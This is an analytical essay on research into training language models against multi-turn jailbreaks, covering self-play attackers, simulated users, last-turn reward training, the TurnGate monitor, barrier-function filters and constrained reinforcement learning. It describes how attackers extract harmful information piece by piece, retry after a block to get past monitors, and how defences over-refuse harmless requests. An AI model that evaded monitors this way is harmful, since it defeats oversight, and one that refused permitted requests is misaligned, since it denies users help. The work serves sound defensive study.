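Self-play doesn't fully prevent this collapse. Yu and colleagues tested *MAGIC*'s attacker on four models it hadn't trained against. Its success rate fell from 43.9% midway through training to 14.3% at the end, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker. A defender facing such an opponent gets credit for stopping a few familiar attacks. It may also forget how to handle older ones, which Yu and colleagues measure by retrying earlier attacks and recording how much their success rate has risen.

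They use two remedies. The first sorts attacks into 120 combinations of topic and style and pays the attacker extra for using rare ones. The second keeps a pool of attacks that once worked and mixes some of them into the defender's training. For each attack, the system counts successes $s$, including the one that put the attack in the pool, and failures $f$. It estimates the threat as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

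Before each round, the system multiplies both counts by a number below 1, such as 0.9. Old evidence then carries less weight, the estimate moves back towards one half, and the system becomes more likely to test the attack again. This directly addresses outdated credit, because the system treats an attack the defender stopped long ago as uncertain.

Late in training, the attacker in *DACE* used 88% of the 120 combinations, compared with 46% for the attacker in *MAGIC*. However, the *DACE* attacker used most of them rarely, so its attacks were only slightly more diverse when measured by entropy, which also reflects how evenly an attacker uses the combinations. The entropy was 3.46 for *DACE* and 3.38 for *MAGIC*, equivalent to about 32 and 29 equally common combinations.

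A multi-turn opponent could also collapse in ways that this grid doesn't record. For example, it might always give a reason when the defender asks for one, or always continue after a refusal. The defender would then learn how well its questions and refusals work only against that habit.

### How well does a simulated user stand in for a person?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable language models did not always simulate users more realistically. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found simulated users too wordy and polite, though giving them a detailed profile helped. In *ToolTurns* (2026), simulated users were also wordier and more cooperative than the users in reference conversations, but scored almost the same on clarity and awareness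 of context.

Whether the user stays in the conversation probably matters more for assigning credit than the user's tone. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in τ-bench, a widely used test of software agents, the simulated user has an assigned goal and can't abandon it. Studies that compare simulators with paid participants can miss this problem because the participants have assigned goals too.

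Training overestimates the value of refusing if simulated users never leave. In the five-turn example, refusing at turn one has a value of only 0.25 because 70% of benign users go without help. If simulated users explained themselves after every refusal and 85% of them eventually got help, the value would be $0.9 \times 0.85 - 0.02 = 0.745$. This is higher than the value of asking, 0.71, so the defender would learn to refuse first.

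The value of asking is less sensitive to this error. In the simulator, 90% of benign users might get help after a question, but asking would still be better than answering in full as long as the true figure were above about 62%. A developer could check both figures by measuring how often real users leave after a question or a refusal.

The simulated attacker is harder to check. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to play an attacker, so developers have to train one specially, and its behaviour then reflects its training examples and reward. The four fidelity studies cover ordinary tasks such as shopping and using software tools, so they provide little evidence about how a malicious user, or a person at risk, would respond to a clarifying question.

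## Is it enough to train only the last turn, or single replies?

Two 2026 defences did well without passing credit between turns. ShallowDefend rewards only the last reply in each conversation, and TRACE trains on single prompts instead of conversations. Critics, branching and opponents that learn may not be worth the extra effort if a developer can get the same safety without them.

### Rewarding only the last reply

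Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model that opens with a refusal usually keeps refusing, while one that opens by agreeing continues much as it would have without safety training. In ShallowDefend, Ma and colleagues use those first tokens to make the decision explicit. At every turn, the defender writes a line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a line stating whether it will comply or refuse, and then its reply. The reply tends to match the decision because a model generates each token based on the ones before it.

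During training, the user's messages come from a script, and the defender answers up to seven of them. Its own replies form the history, so it avoids the mismatch that Gao and colleagues found when another policy had written the earlier replies. Only the last reply earns a reward:

$$R(\tau) = r(s_T, a_T)$$

GRPO compares 16 attempts at the same scripted conversation and updates the model only through the tokens of that last reply.

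The reward comes in two versions. In the label version, a simple rule checks the decision line and gives the defender 1 for "refuse" in a conversation built around a harmful goal or "comply" in a benign one, if a reply follows. This needs no judge because the conversations are already labelled as harmful or benign. In the judge version, a classifier scores the reply itself, and the defender may also steer the user towards something safe. Half the training conversations are harmful and half are benign.

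Ma and colleagues reward only the last turn because the attacks they study look innocent until the end. They argue that rewarding every turn would mostly reward easy turns and teach the model to defend only where defending is easy. Training on the last turn can still change the earlier replies, since every turn uses the same model parameters, but no reward depends on whether those replies improve.

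### How it compares with other defences

Ma and colleagues trained every method in the table on the same data. The safe rate is an average over five sets of multi-turn attacks, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused. MTSA, described in the previous section, credits a reply for the rest of the conversation. X-Boundary separates harmful from benign requests in the model's internal representations, and MUSE-D is a variant of DPO.

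| Defender | Llama-3.1-8B: safe | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Qwen3-8B: safe | Qwen3-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 38.4% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 8.4% | 85.7% | 20.4% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 16.8% | 64.6% | 18.8% |
| ShallowDefend, label version | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |
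| ShallowDefend, judge version | 92.9% | 21.6% | 87.6% | 16.8% |

ShallowDefend has the highest average safe rate on both models, although Ma and colleagues consider the judge version on Qwen only comparable to the best competing method. But it also increases over-refusal. On XSB, a second test of harmless requests, the over-refusal rate rose from 30.0% to at least 50.0% with Llama and from 15.6% to at least 42.6% with Qwen.

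The instruction to write a decision explains only part of the gain. Without training, it raised the safe rate by 1 to 6 points on Llama and by about 25 on Qwen. Training added another 16 to 32 points.

The competing methods may have been undertuned, at least on Llama. On Qwen, the published settings for DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary produced defenders no safer than the untrained model, so Ma and colleagues adjusted the settings for each method. For DPO, they raised the learning rate and made eight passes through the data. DPO then gained 34 points on Qwen, compared with 9.5 on Llama, where they kept its published settings. More tuning on Llama might have narrowed the gap there too.

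MTSA looks ahead and ShallowDefend trains on the last turn, but the two methods also differ in their loss functions and in whether the model states a decision. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision line from the judge version and kept everything else, safety fell on every test set. On attacks written by people, it fell below that of the untrained model. Training on the last turn is therefore not enough by itself to explain ShallowDefend's lead in the table.

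A better comparison for credit across turns is MTSA against DPO, since both learn from preferred and rejected replies. On Llama they are level. On Qwen, MTSA is 4.6 points safer, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts is 12 points higher. MTSA was at a disadvantage, though, because it normally trains against an opponent that reacts and learns, and this comparison appears to have given it only conversations with scripted users. MTSA credits a reply for what the user does next, which provides little information when the user is scripted.

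### Credit inside the reply

ShallowDefend assigns credit over time, but only within one reply. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues updated the defender only through the tokens up to the decision. This made it more robust and did not change the quality of its answers, but over-refusal rose moderately. It was therefore enough to assign all the credit to the decision and none to the rest of the reply.

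They also tested whether the decision controls the reply by overwriting it on 104 final messages from held-out attacks. When they set the decision to refuse, even the untrained models replied safely every time. When they set it to comply, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained models were still much safer than the untrained ones. Training on the whole last reply therefore seems to affect the reply as well as the label.

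### How much do the judges agree?

The main results rely on one language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether a reply was harmful. Five other judges scored the same tests, and their verdicts were only moderately correlated. On CoSafe, one of the five test sets, the untrained Qwen model was safe 31.5% of the time according to the strictest judge and 97.3% according to the most lenient.

These large differences matter more because the judges don't all rank the defenders in the same order. On Qwen, the label version still does well, with the highest score in 22 of the 25 combinations of judge and test set. The judge version is less consistent and falls outside the top two in 9 of the 25.

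Some of the competing methods' apparent gains depend on the judge. On the test set built from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, GPT-5-mini rated Llama safer after training with DPO or MTSA, but all five other judges rated it less safe. DPO raised the safe rate from 54.5% to 61.6% according to GPT-5-mini but lowered it from 83.8% to 69.8% according to the HarmBench classifier. I would be wary of any conclusion about credit assignment that rests on a difference of a few points in the main table.

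One of the five extra judges, the HarmBench classifier, supplied the reward for training the judge version, so its good scores for that version are not independent evidence. Ma and colleagues describe all five judges as held out from training, which is true for the label version, since it uses no judge, but not for the judge version.

### Why did spreading the reward make the model less safe?

In the most direct challenge to credit across turns, Ma and colleagues spread the outcome reward over all the turns instead of giving it to the last one. Safety fell, and over-refusal dropped to its lowest level in the set of experiments. They conclude that spreading the reward weakens the safety decision and pushes the model towards complying with everything.

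Zhou and colleagues found the opposite with customer service agents, but much of the difference comes from the tasks. Changing a customer's order takes several necessary steps, which means many turns deserve credit. In a scripted attack that the judge scores on the last reply, the defender can usually succeed by refusing at the end, whatever it said before.

Suppose the defender refuses the last message of a scripted attack 60% of the time, regardless of its earlier replies. A refusal earns 1 and harmful help earns 0. The advantages should then be

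| Reply | Correct advantage | Advantage under an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the first four, before a refusal at turn five | 0 | +0.4 |
| Any of the first four, before harmful help at turn five | 0 | −0.6 |
| Refusal at turn five | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Harmful help at turn five | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The even split gives the last reply the right advantage and adds noise to the other four. That noise averages out over many conversations, but in a limited training run those four replies contribute nothing useful, and the decisive last reply may get a smaller share of each update.

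This suggests that the defender may have learned less, which differs from the explanation Ma and colleagues give. Before training, the same model with the same instructions was also less safe and refused fewer harmless requests. A longer run, or one that kept the last turn's share of the update constant, would help distinguish the two explanations.

In either case, the experiment tests an even split of credit across turns, not an estimate of what each turn contributed. An accurate critic would give the first four replies in this example no credit and the last one all of it, as ShallowDefend does. With scripted users like these, good credit assignment is nearly the same as training on only the last turn.

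### Learning from single prompts

Li and colleagues go further in TRACE and train without any conversations. Their data are 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply to learn from and a harmful one to avoid. The method computes a discounted return over the tokens of a single reply, although its full name includes the word "trajectory".

To calculate it, TRACE compares two frozen models. One is the original model, and the other is a copy that someone has altered to remove its tendency to refuse. For each token $y_j$ of the safe reply, the score is the difference in log-probability between them:

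$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log \pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<j}$ is the reply so far. A high score means that the token is much more likely from a model that can refuse. TRACE then adds up the scores from each token to the end of the reply, with later ones discounted:

$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}$$

Suppose a reply begins "I cannot help", with scores of 1.2, 2.0 and 0.3 and nothing afterwards. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the returns are:

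| Token | Own score | Return |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.2 | 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.15 = 2.275 |
| cannot | 2.0 | 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.15 |
| help | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The token "cannot" has the highest individual score, but "I" has a slightly higher return because it leads to "cannot". After the returns are rescaled, tokens with higher returns get more weight when the model learns to imitate the safe reply.

A second part of the method finds the tokens in the harmful reply that have become most likely relative to the original model, then lowers the probability of those tokens and of their likely substitutes. A third part penalises large gradients, which is meant to keep training from damaging the model's other abilities.

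With $\lambda = 0.5$, a score ten tokens later counts for only about 0.1% of its value, so almost no credit would reach an earlier turn even if the calculation continued across turns. This short-range credit still makes a large difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average multi-turn attack success rate was 43.6% when each token got only its own score, 27.1% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 40.3% with $\lambda = 0.9$. Li and colleagues tried out their settings on this same model, so the 27.1% figure may somewhat overstate the benefit.

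### When would single-prompt training carry over to conversations?

The fragility proposition described earlier says that a low training loss on single prompts guarantees nothing about longer conversations. Li and colleagues therefore ask what else would have to be true. They compare each risky point in a conversation with a point in the training data that has the same harmful intent, and derive the bound

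$$\mathcal{R}_T(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \big[1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta})\big]\,\mathcal{B}_{\text{base}} + L$$

$\mathcal{R}_T$ is the expected number of unsafe replies in $T$ turns. The other quantities are:

- The risk budget $\mathcal{B}_{\text{base}}$ is the total probability that the original model would give to unsafe next tokens, added up over all the risky points.
- Coverage $\rho$ is the share of that budget at points with a good enough match in the training data.
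- Suppression $\Delta$ measures how far training reduced the unsafe probability at the matching points. A value of 2 means a reduction of at least 86%.
- Slack $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between a point in a conversation and its match. A value of 0.25 lets the unsafe probability be up to 28% higher in one than in the other.
- Leakage $L$ is any increase in unsafe probability at points without a good match.

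With coverage of 0.8, suppression of 2 and slack of 0.25, the remaining share of the budget is $1 - 0.8 \times (1 - e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.38$.

| Coverage | Suppression | Slack | Share of the budget left, before leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.25 | 69% |
| 0.8 | Unlimited | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The slack counts twice in the bound because the argument goes from the conversation to the training prompt and back. A slack of 1 therefore cancels a suppression of 2, and the bound does not guarantee any reduction.

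That is a demanding condition for multi-turn safety. If the trained model gives an unsafe token a probability of 1% after a direct request and 10% at the matching point in a conversation, slack must be at least $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Training would then need to cut the unsafe probability about a hundredfold before the bound guaranteed any reduction. Slack contains the whole effect of the conversation's history, and Li and colleagues report no estimate of slack or coverage.

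The budget can also be too large to be useful. If each of five replies has 100 risky points, each with an unsafe probability of 5%, the budget is 25, and 38% of it is 9.5 unsafe replies, more than the five replies in the conversation. The budget also evaluates the original model on the histories that the new model reaches, so a smaller budget doesn't prove that the new model is safer than the original was in its own conversations.

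The bound gives conditions under which training on single replies would be enough, but no evidence that those conditions hold, so the case for TRACE depends on its experiments.

### Results against users who adapt

Li and colleagues tested TRACE on five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and seven sets of multi-turn attacks. It had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations, averaging 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for previous methods. Choosing the best previous method separately for each model lowers the comparison figure to 51.88%.

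These percentages compare TRACE with other training methods, not rates before and after training. The rates before training are partly unreliable, because all seven are identical to two decimal places for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-27B, almost certainly due to a copying error.

Unlike ShallowDefend, TRACE was tested against attackers that adapted to its replies. For the three smaller models, the table averages the reported rates separately for the two sets with scripted users and the five with adaptive users.

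| Model | Scripted: before | Scripted: after | Adaptive: before | Adaptive: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 63.2% | 16.0% | 61.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7% | 20.2% | 61.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 44.5% | 15.9% | 61.2% | 31.9% |

Attack success fell by about two thirds with scripted users and by half with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks may be harder for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the users' reactions caused the gap. Still, a test with scripted users alone would have made TRACE look considerably safer. The hardest adaptive attack succeeded 54% of the time on average across the five models.

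TRACE also made Llama refuse more harmless requests, 17.2% of the safe XSTest prompts compared with 5.5% before. A milder setting reduced this to 12.2% and kept average attack success at 31.3%. W-DOOR, one of the strongest competing methods, had nearly the same over-refusal rate, 11.8%, but an attack success rate of 59.3%. More frequent refusal therefore can't explain TRACE's gain over W-DOOR.

Both papers use the same set of human-written attacks, replayed from a script. Against these attacks, ShallowDefend, which was trained without any conversations, did about as well as TRACE, which was trained on whole conversations. According to the HarmBench classifier, the attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time against Llama trained with TRACE, 27.0% against the label version of ShallowDefend, and 17.5% against the judge version. However, the judge version had trained on that classifier's scores, and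 TRACE's test is stricter because it counts a failure at any turn, while ShallowDefend's counts only a failure at the last turn.

This is strong evidence that a developer can prevent many multi-turn failures by making single replies safer. It doesn't rule out a further benefit from assigning credit across turns, because all seven methods compared with TRACE also trained on single prompts.

### What a scripted user leaves out

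A scripted user doesn't react, so an early reply matters only through its effect on the model's own later behaviour. A defender that makes a fresh decision at every turn may be less influenced by its earlier replies.

In the five-turn example, asking about the user's purpose would therefore lose most or all of its advantage over answering in full, so training would favour it little, if at all. Ma and colleagues acknowledge adaptive attackers as an open limitation.

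Scoring only the last reply also misses the harm done when a user collects information piece by piece. If a harmful project needs five pieces of information and the defender supplies four before refusing the fifth, ShallowDefend's reward treats the conversation as a complete success, whereas a reward that included the earlier replies would not.

Which turn comes last also depends partly on the script. A real user who is refused at turn five can send a sixth message, and the refusal then becomes an earlier reply whose consequences matter. ShallowDefend's training doesn't distinguish a refusal that ends an attack from one that prompts a better attempt.

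The rewards also omit clarifying questions. The label version uses only the labels "comply" and "refuse", so a defender that asks a useful question gets no credit. TRACE has a similar gap because it trains only on harmful requests. The opening question about location sharing is not harmful, so TRACE doesn't train the model to answer it.

### The missing experiment

The obvious next test is to train several versions of the same model against adaptive users, changing only how credit is assigned across turns. Every version would use ShallowDefend's decision format, the same reward for the whole conversation and the same number of training conversations.

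| Version | Which replies learn | Credit from later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | The last one | None |
| Even split | All of them | The same outcome for every turn |
| Immediate critic | All of them | None, because the discount is zero |
| Long-term critic | All of them | An estimate of what each reply leads to |

The comparison between the two critics matters most, and it is the one missing for Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling. A fifth version could start from a model already trained with TRACE, to test whether assigning credit across turns still helps once single replies are much safer.

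Each version should then be tested with both scripted and adaptive users, including attackers not used in training. If early replies matter because of how users react to them, the long-term critic should have an advantage with adaptive users and lose most of it with scripted ones. If the advantage is the same with both, it probably comes from how the model handles its own earlier replies.

The judges should score every turn, and the test should include benign users who can explain themselves or leave. A difference between attack success rates of 30% and 25% would reach two standard errors with about 640 adversarial conversations per version. That is fewer than the 3,738 test conversations Ma and colleagues already used, though adaptive users require more compute because a second model has to write their messages.

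## When should the model step in, given the cost to benign users?

Refusing at turn one prevents the most harm, but the defender has seen only one message. By turn five it has much more evidence, but a malicious user may already have most of what they wanted. This is a stopping problem, because at every turn the defender must either intervene permanently or let the conversation continue. Intervening too soon harms benign users who happened to look suspicious.

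### How quickly does suspicion build up?

Suppose 10% of users are malicious, and each turn brings a sign that is twice as likely to come from a malicious user as from a benign one. By Bayes' rule, each sign doubles the odds of malice:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 2^n$$

The probability of malice $p$ is 0.10 before any sign, 0.18 after one ($n = 1$), 0.31 after two and 0.47 after three.

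The payoffs determine how much suspicion is enough to refuse. Suppose a refusal ends the conversation and is worth zero, and a full answer has the same effects as in the five-turn example. If $p$ is the probability that the user is malicious, the answer is worth $0.95(1-p) - 4p$, which falls to zero at about $p = 0.19$. The defender should answer after one sign, when $p$ is still below this threshold, and refuse after two, when $p$ is above it.

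But a value of zero assumes that a wrongful refusal does no harm. If turning away a benign user has a value of −1 instead, because some of them need help urgently, the switching point rises to about 0.33 and two signs are no longer enough. The starting probability matters just as much. If only 1% of users are malicious, it takes five signs to pass 0.19.

The doubling also assumes that the signs are independent given the user's type. Two messages about the same former partner partly repeat the same evidence, so counting both in full makes the defender overconfident. Averaging a suspicion score over turns, by contrast, gives accumulating evidence too little weight, because five weak signs count for no more than one. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a paper on filtering conversations in several stages, cites an analysis that found such averages insufficient by construction.

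Early turns do seem to contain some evidence of whether an attack will succeed. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) represented conversations as paths through a space of meanings and predicted an attack's success from the shape of its path. Their predictions beat chance even from short openings. Their simple classifiers were almost perfect on this task, but largely because they used the total number of turns, which a defender at turn two doesn't yet know.

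### Asking or waiting changes the threshold

The switch at 0.19 applies only if the defender must either answer or refuse. In the five-turn example, asking about the purpose is worth $0.90(1-p) - p$, so refusal becomes the best choice only when $p$ exceeds 0.47, after the fourth sign. This threshold is slightly higher than the earlier one of 0.43 because a refusal here helps nobody.

Waiting has a similar effect. Suppose the defender can spend one turn on something harmless, during which 80% of malicious users and 40% of benign ones give another suspicious sign. It then refuses if it sees the sign and answers in full if it doesn't. Waiting is worth $0.57(1-p) - 0.8p$, so the single threshold splits in two:

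| Probability of malice | Best choice, if waiting is free | Best choice, if waiting costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.11 to 0.13 | Wait | Answer |
| 0.13 to 0.34 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.34 to 0.42 | Wait | Refuse |
| Above 0.42 | Refuse | Refuse |

A defender that can wait should therefore not refuse yet after two signs, at 0.31. But waiting has this much value only if the user gains nothing dangerous in the meantime and the next message is informative. A malicious user who knows which sign the defender is looking for can avoid giving it.

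### TurnGate

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) decide when to step in based on the information the user has obtained. They built TurnGate, a separate model that reads the conversation and the assistant's next reply before the user sees it, then passes or blocks the reply. It aims to step in at the closure turn $t^*$, the first turn at which the reply would complete the information needed for a harmful goal. Two conversations with the same user messages can have different closure turns because one assistant may reveal more than another.

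Shen and colleagues score the monitor by when it first blocks, at turn $\eta$:

| Conversation | First block | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Never | A reward |
| Benign | Any turn | A penalty for over-refusal |
| Harmful | At $t^*$ | A reward |
| Harmful | Before $t^*$ | A penalty that may shrink as $\eta$ nears $t^*$ |
| Harmful | After $t^*$ or never | A penalty for a missed harm |

In one version, the penalty for an early block is proportional to $1 - \eta/t^*$, so blocking at turn $\eta = 3$ when the harm would be complete at turn $t^* = 5$ receives 40% of the maximum penalty. This penalty is odd, since blocking a malicious user early deprives nobody of legitimate help. Shen and colleagues include it to discourage blocking without enough reason, but blocking a benign conversation already carries a separate penalty.

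The training data, MTID, cover chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker adapted to a commercial model's replies until a judge decided that the model had supplied enough, and that turn was labeled $t^*$. A second model checked that the conversation was sufficient at $t^*$ but not one turn earlier. For comparison, Shen and colleagues generated benign conversations with the same technical vocabulary. The full set has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations, generated from 400 starting requests of each kind.

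Because these labels give the right action at every turn, most of the credit assignment is done in advance, and the monitor doesn't have to infer from a late outcome which turn mattered. TurnGate, a 4-billion-parameter model, first learns to imitate the labels, with more weight on turns where a mistake is more serious. Reinforcement learning then adds up the rewards of later turns. The table shows results on requests held out from training.

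| Monitor | Benign conversations never blocked | Harmful: blocked at $t^*$ | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a standard safety filter | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, shown the replies | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, shown only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Small model, one label per conversation | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
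| Small model, weighted turn labels | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

The model trained with one label per conversation had no information about the turn at which to step in. It learned to recognise the kind of conversation that ends badly, so it blocked most of those conversations too soon, along with 39% of benign conversations.

Shen and colleagues' figures suggest that reinforcement learning improved TurnGate mainly by making it block more often, though they credit the gain to more accurate timing. The share of harmful conversations it missed fell by 20 points, but early blocks accounted for 13 of those points and blocks at the right turn for only 7. Among the harmful conversations it blocked, the share blocked at the right turn fell from 55% to 50%. Safety still improved, because an early block also prevents the harm, and the share of benign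 conversations passed hardly changed.

When most users are benign, blocking 16.6% of benign conversations disrupts many of them. If 100 out of 1,000 conversations are malicious, TurnGate would block about 149 benign conversations and 82 malicious ones. Assuming that every unblocked attack would succeed and that a successful attack is ten times as bad as blocking a benign conversation, TurnGate is worth using when more than about 2% of users are malicious. Ordinary conversations should cause fewer false alarms, since Shen and colleagues chose benign conversations that resemble attacks.

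The false alarm rate also depends on the training data. Monitors that Shen and colleagues trained and tested on a single subject passed 97.4% of benign conversations in chemistry and 92.9% in cybersecurity, compared with 83.4% for the combined monitor. They performed worse on an unfamiliar subject. The monitor trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of the harms in cybersecurity, while the one trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%.

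In a live test, a blocked attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. It succeeded against TurnGate 26% of the time when allowed the fewest attempts, and just under 68% of the time when allowed five times as many. TurnGate is trained as if a block ends the conversation, but a persistent attacker can learn from the block and try again.

Even so, a check before delivery can stop the reply that completes the harm. Another defence, *THRD* (2026), judges each reply only after delivery and uses the verdict at the next turn. The paper argues that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation. This is reasonable early in a conversation, but at the closure turn the user has the harmful reply before the verdict can be used.

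A monitor can intervene sooner without raising more false alarms. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested five models on live conversations, 240 of them scams and 60 legitimate. Llama-3.1-8B intervened before the scammer's unsafe request in 21% of scams and wrongly intervened in 32% of legitimate conversations. Another model intervened before the request in half of the scams and raised one false alarm. Qwen2.5-7B never intervened.

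### Dead ends

Shen and colleagues describe the closure turn as the first irreversible boundary in a conversation. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied irreversibility in intensive care in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They define a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does next. The opposite is a rescue state, from which some sequence of good choices guarantees recovery, though bad treatment can take a patient out of it.

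Their method learns from hospital records which treatments to avoid, without trying to find the best one. It gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Under the best possible later treatment, the action value $Q_D^*(s,a)$ is then minus the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment $a$. This gives a cap on how often any policy should choose that treatment:

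$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to a dead end 80% of the time, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy can meet this limit without knowing which states are dead ends. They train one network to detect the risk of dead ends and a second on recoveries, and use the second to confirm the first one's warnings.

They applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method raised a "red flag" when the estimated risk passed 25%, and a "yellow flag" at 15%, which gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. By their estimate, 2.7% of the patients who died were already in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. But the test set had only 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, so those rates mean about eight correct flags and five false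 ones. The records also can't prove that any death was unavoidable, because they show only the treatments that doctors gave.

For rare harms, the cap is too permissive to use alone. In the five-turn example, a full answer at turn one leads to harm 4% of the time, so the cap would let the defender answer in full 96% of the time, even if it behaves as usual in later turns.

### Does a conversation have dead ends?

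Fatemi and colleagues suggest dialogue as a possible application, but a defender, unlike a doctor, can always refuse at turn five. If the bad outcome is harmful help from the defender, then after any harmless first reply the defender can still avoid that outcome by behaving perfectly from then on. The lowest achievable probability of harm is therefore zero, so the cap at turn one does not restrict that reply.

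The answer changes if the bad outcome is defined by what the user is able to do. In the earlier case of a harm assembled from five pieces of information, suppose the defender has supplied four. If the fifth is easy to find online, refusing to supply it won't keep the user from getting it, and the conversation has already reached a dead end. TurnGate's exact timing would be too late for this user. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn depends on what an attacker already knows.

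There are also states that a better model could escape but the actual defender usually doesn't. If a defender tends to copy its earlier concessions, it may be unlikely to refuse at turn five after four compliant replies. A critic that estimates the defender's own future behaviour would detect this, but Fatemi's $Q_D^*$ would not, because it assumes the best possible behaviour from then on. The remedy might be to train a better refusal at turn five without changing the response at turn one.

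A refusal that makes a person at risk leave may be the clearest dead end in a conversation. TurnGate's block also ends the conversation, at least in training, for every benign user it stops. Shen and colleagues name clarifying questions and safe alternatives as natural extensions, and either would let the user continue.

### Barrier functions

Once a conversation reaches a dead end, it is too late to step in. Engineers who design safe robots often use a barrier function, which marks a region that the system should never leave. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) adapted this idea to dialogue. They call a conversation invariantly safe if its replies stay within a safe set whatever reasonable message the user sends next. A reply that is harmless in itself can still fall outside this set if it leaves the conversation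 one message away from harm.

They summarise the conversation so far as a list of numbers $x$, and train a small network $h(x,u)$ to predict whether the next message $u$ will produce an unsafe reply. It compares the probability of an unsafe reply with that of the most likely safe rating, so a negative value means safe. The barrier function takes the worst case over possible next messages:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{u}\, h(x,u) + \eta$$

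The conversation is in the safe set if $\phi(x) < 0$. A larger safety margin $\eta$ makes the safe set smaller.

In use, the system checks the user's actual message instead of searching for that worst message, and filters it out if $h(x,u) + \eta$ is zero or more. This check on the present turn takes the history into account, but it doesn't stop the model from giving a reply that leaves it exposed. The proof of invariant safety also assumes that the attacks in the data are the worst possible ones and that the learned summary follows real conversations accurately.

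With a margin of 0.001, the filter reduced the success of three kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-4o from 60.0%, 56.5% and 72.5% to 3.5%, 26.0% and 32.5%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 2.6%. For Llama-3-8B, the cost to benign users appeared somewhere else:

| Llama-3-8B | No filter | Margin 0 | Margin 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of three attacks | 42.7% | 26.3% | 12.3% |
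| Over-refusal on XSTest | 7.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.7% |

MMLU tests general knowledge, so the stricter filter was blocking ordinary exam questions. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar questions that arrive without a surrounding conversation. A developer who checked only XSTest's suspicious-sounding questions would have missed most of the damage. In a sample conversation from the same paper, $h$ was −0.0010 at a turn the judge rated fairly safe and +0.0002 at the harmful turn, so a margin of 0.001 would have blocked both. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which applies a barrier inside the language model, reports the same trade-off between stronger correction and over-refusal.

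### Limiting harm separately from reward

All the thresholds above depend on someone deciding that harm is ten times as bad as help is good. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces that number with a limit. The defender maximises its expected reward $R$, which counts only help, while keeping expected harm $C$ below a chosen level $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$$

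The usual way to train this is to subtract $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$ from the reward, raising the penalty $\lambda$ during training when harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm is below the limit. Helpfulness and harm can each have their own critic, so an early reply gets separate credit for help and blame for harm. Its overall advantage is $A^R - \lambda A^C$.

In the five-turn example, the choice of limit has uneven effects:

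| Limit on harmful conversations | Best choice at turn one | Conversations where a benign user gets help | Equivalent penalty for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Answer in full a third of the time, otherwise ask | 82.5% | 1.5 |
| 1% | Always ask | 81.0% | Anything from 1.5 to 67.5 |
| 0.5% | Ask three eighths of the time, otherwise refuse | 47.3% | 67.5 |

Benign users lose almost nothing when the limit is tightened from 2% to 1%, but they lose 34 points when it is tightened further to 0.5%, because the defender has run out of questions to ask and has to start refusing. In the original example, a wide range of penalties, including the 10 used there, leads to the same behaviour, so the exact value hardly matters.

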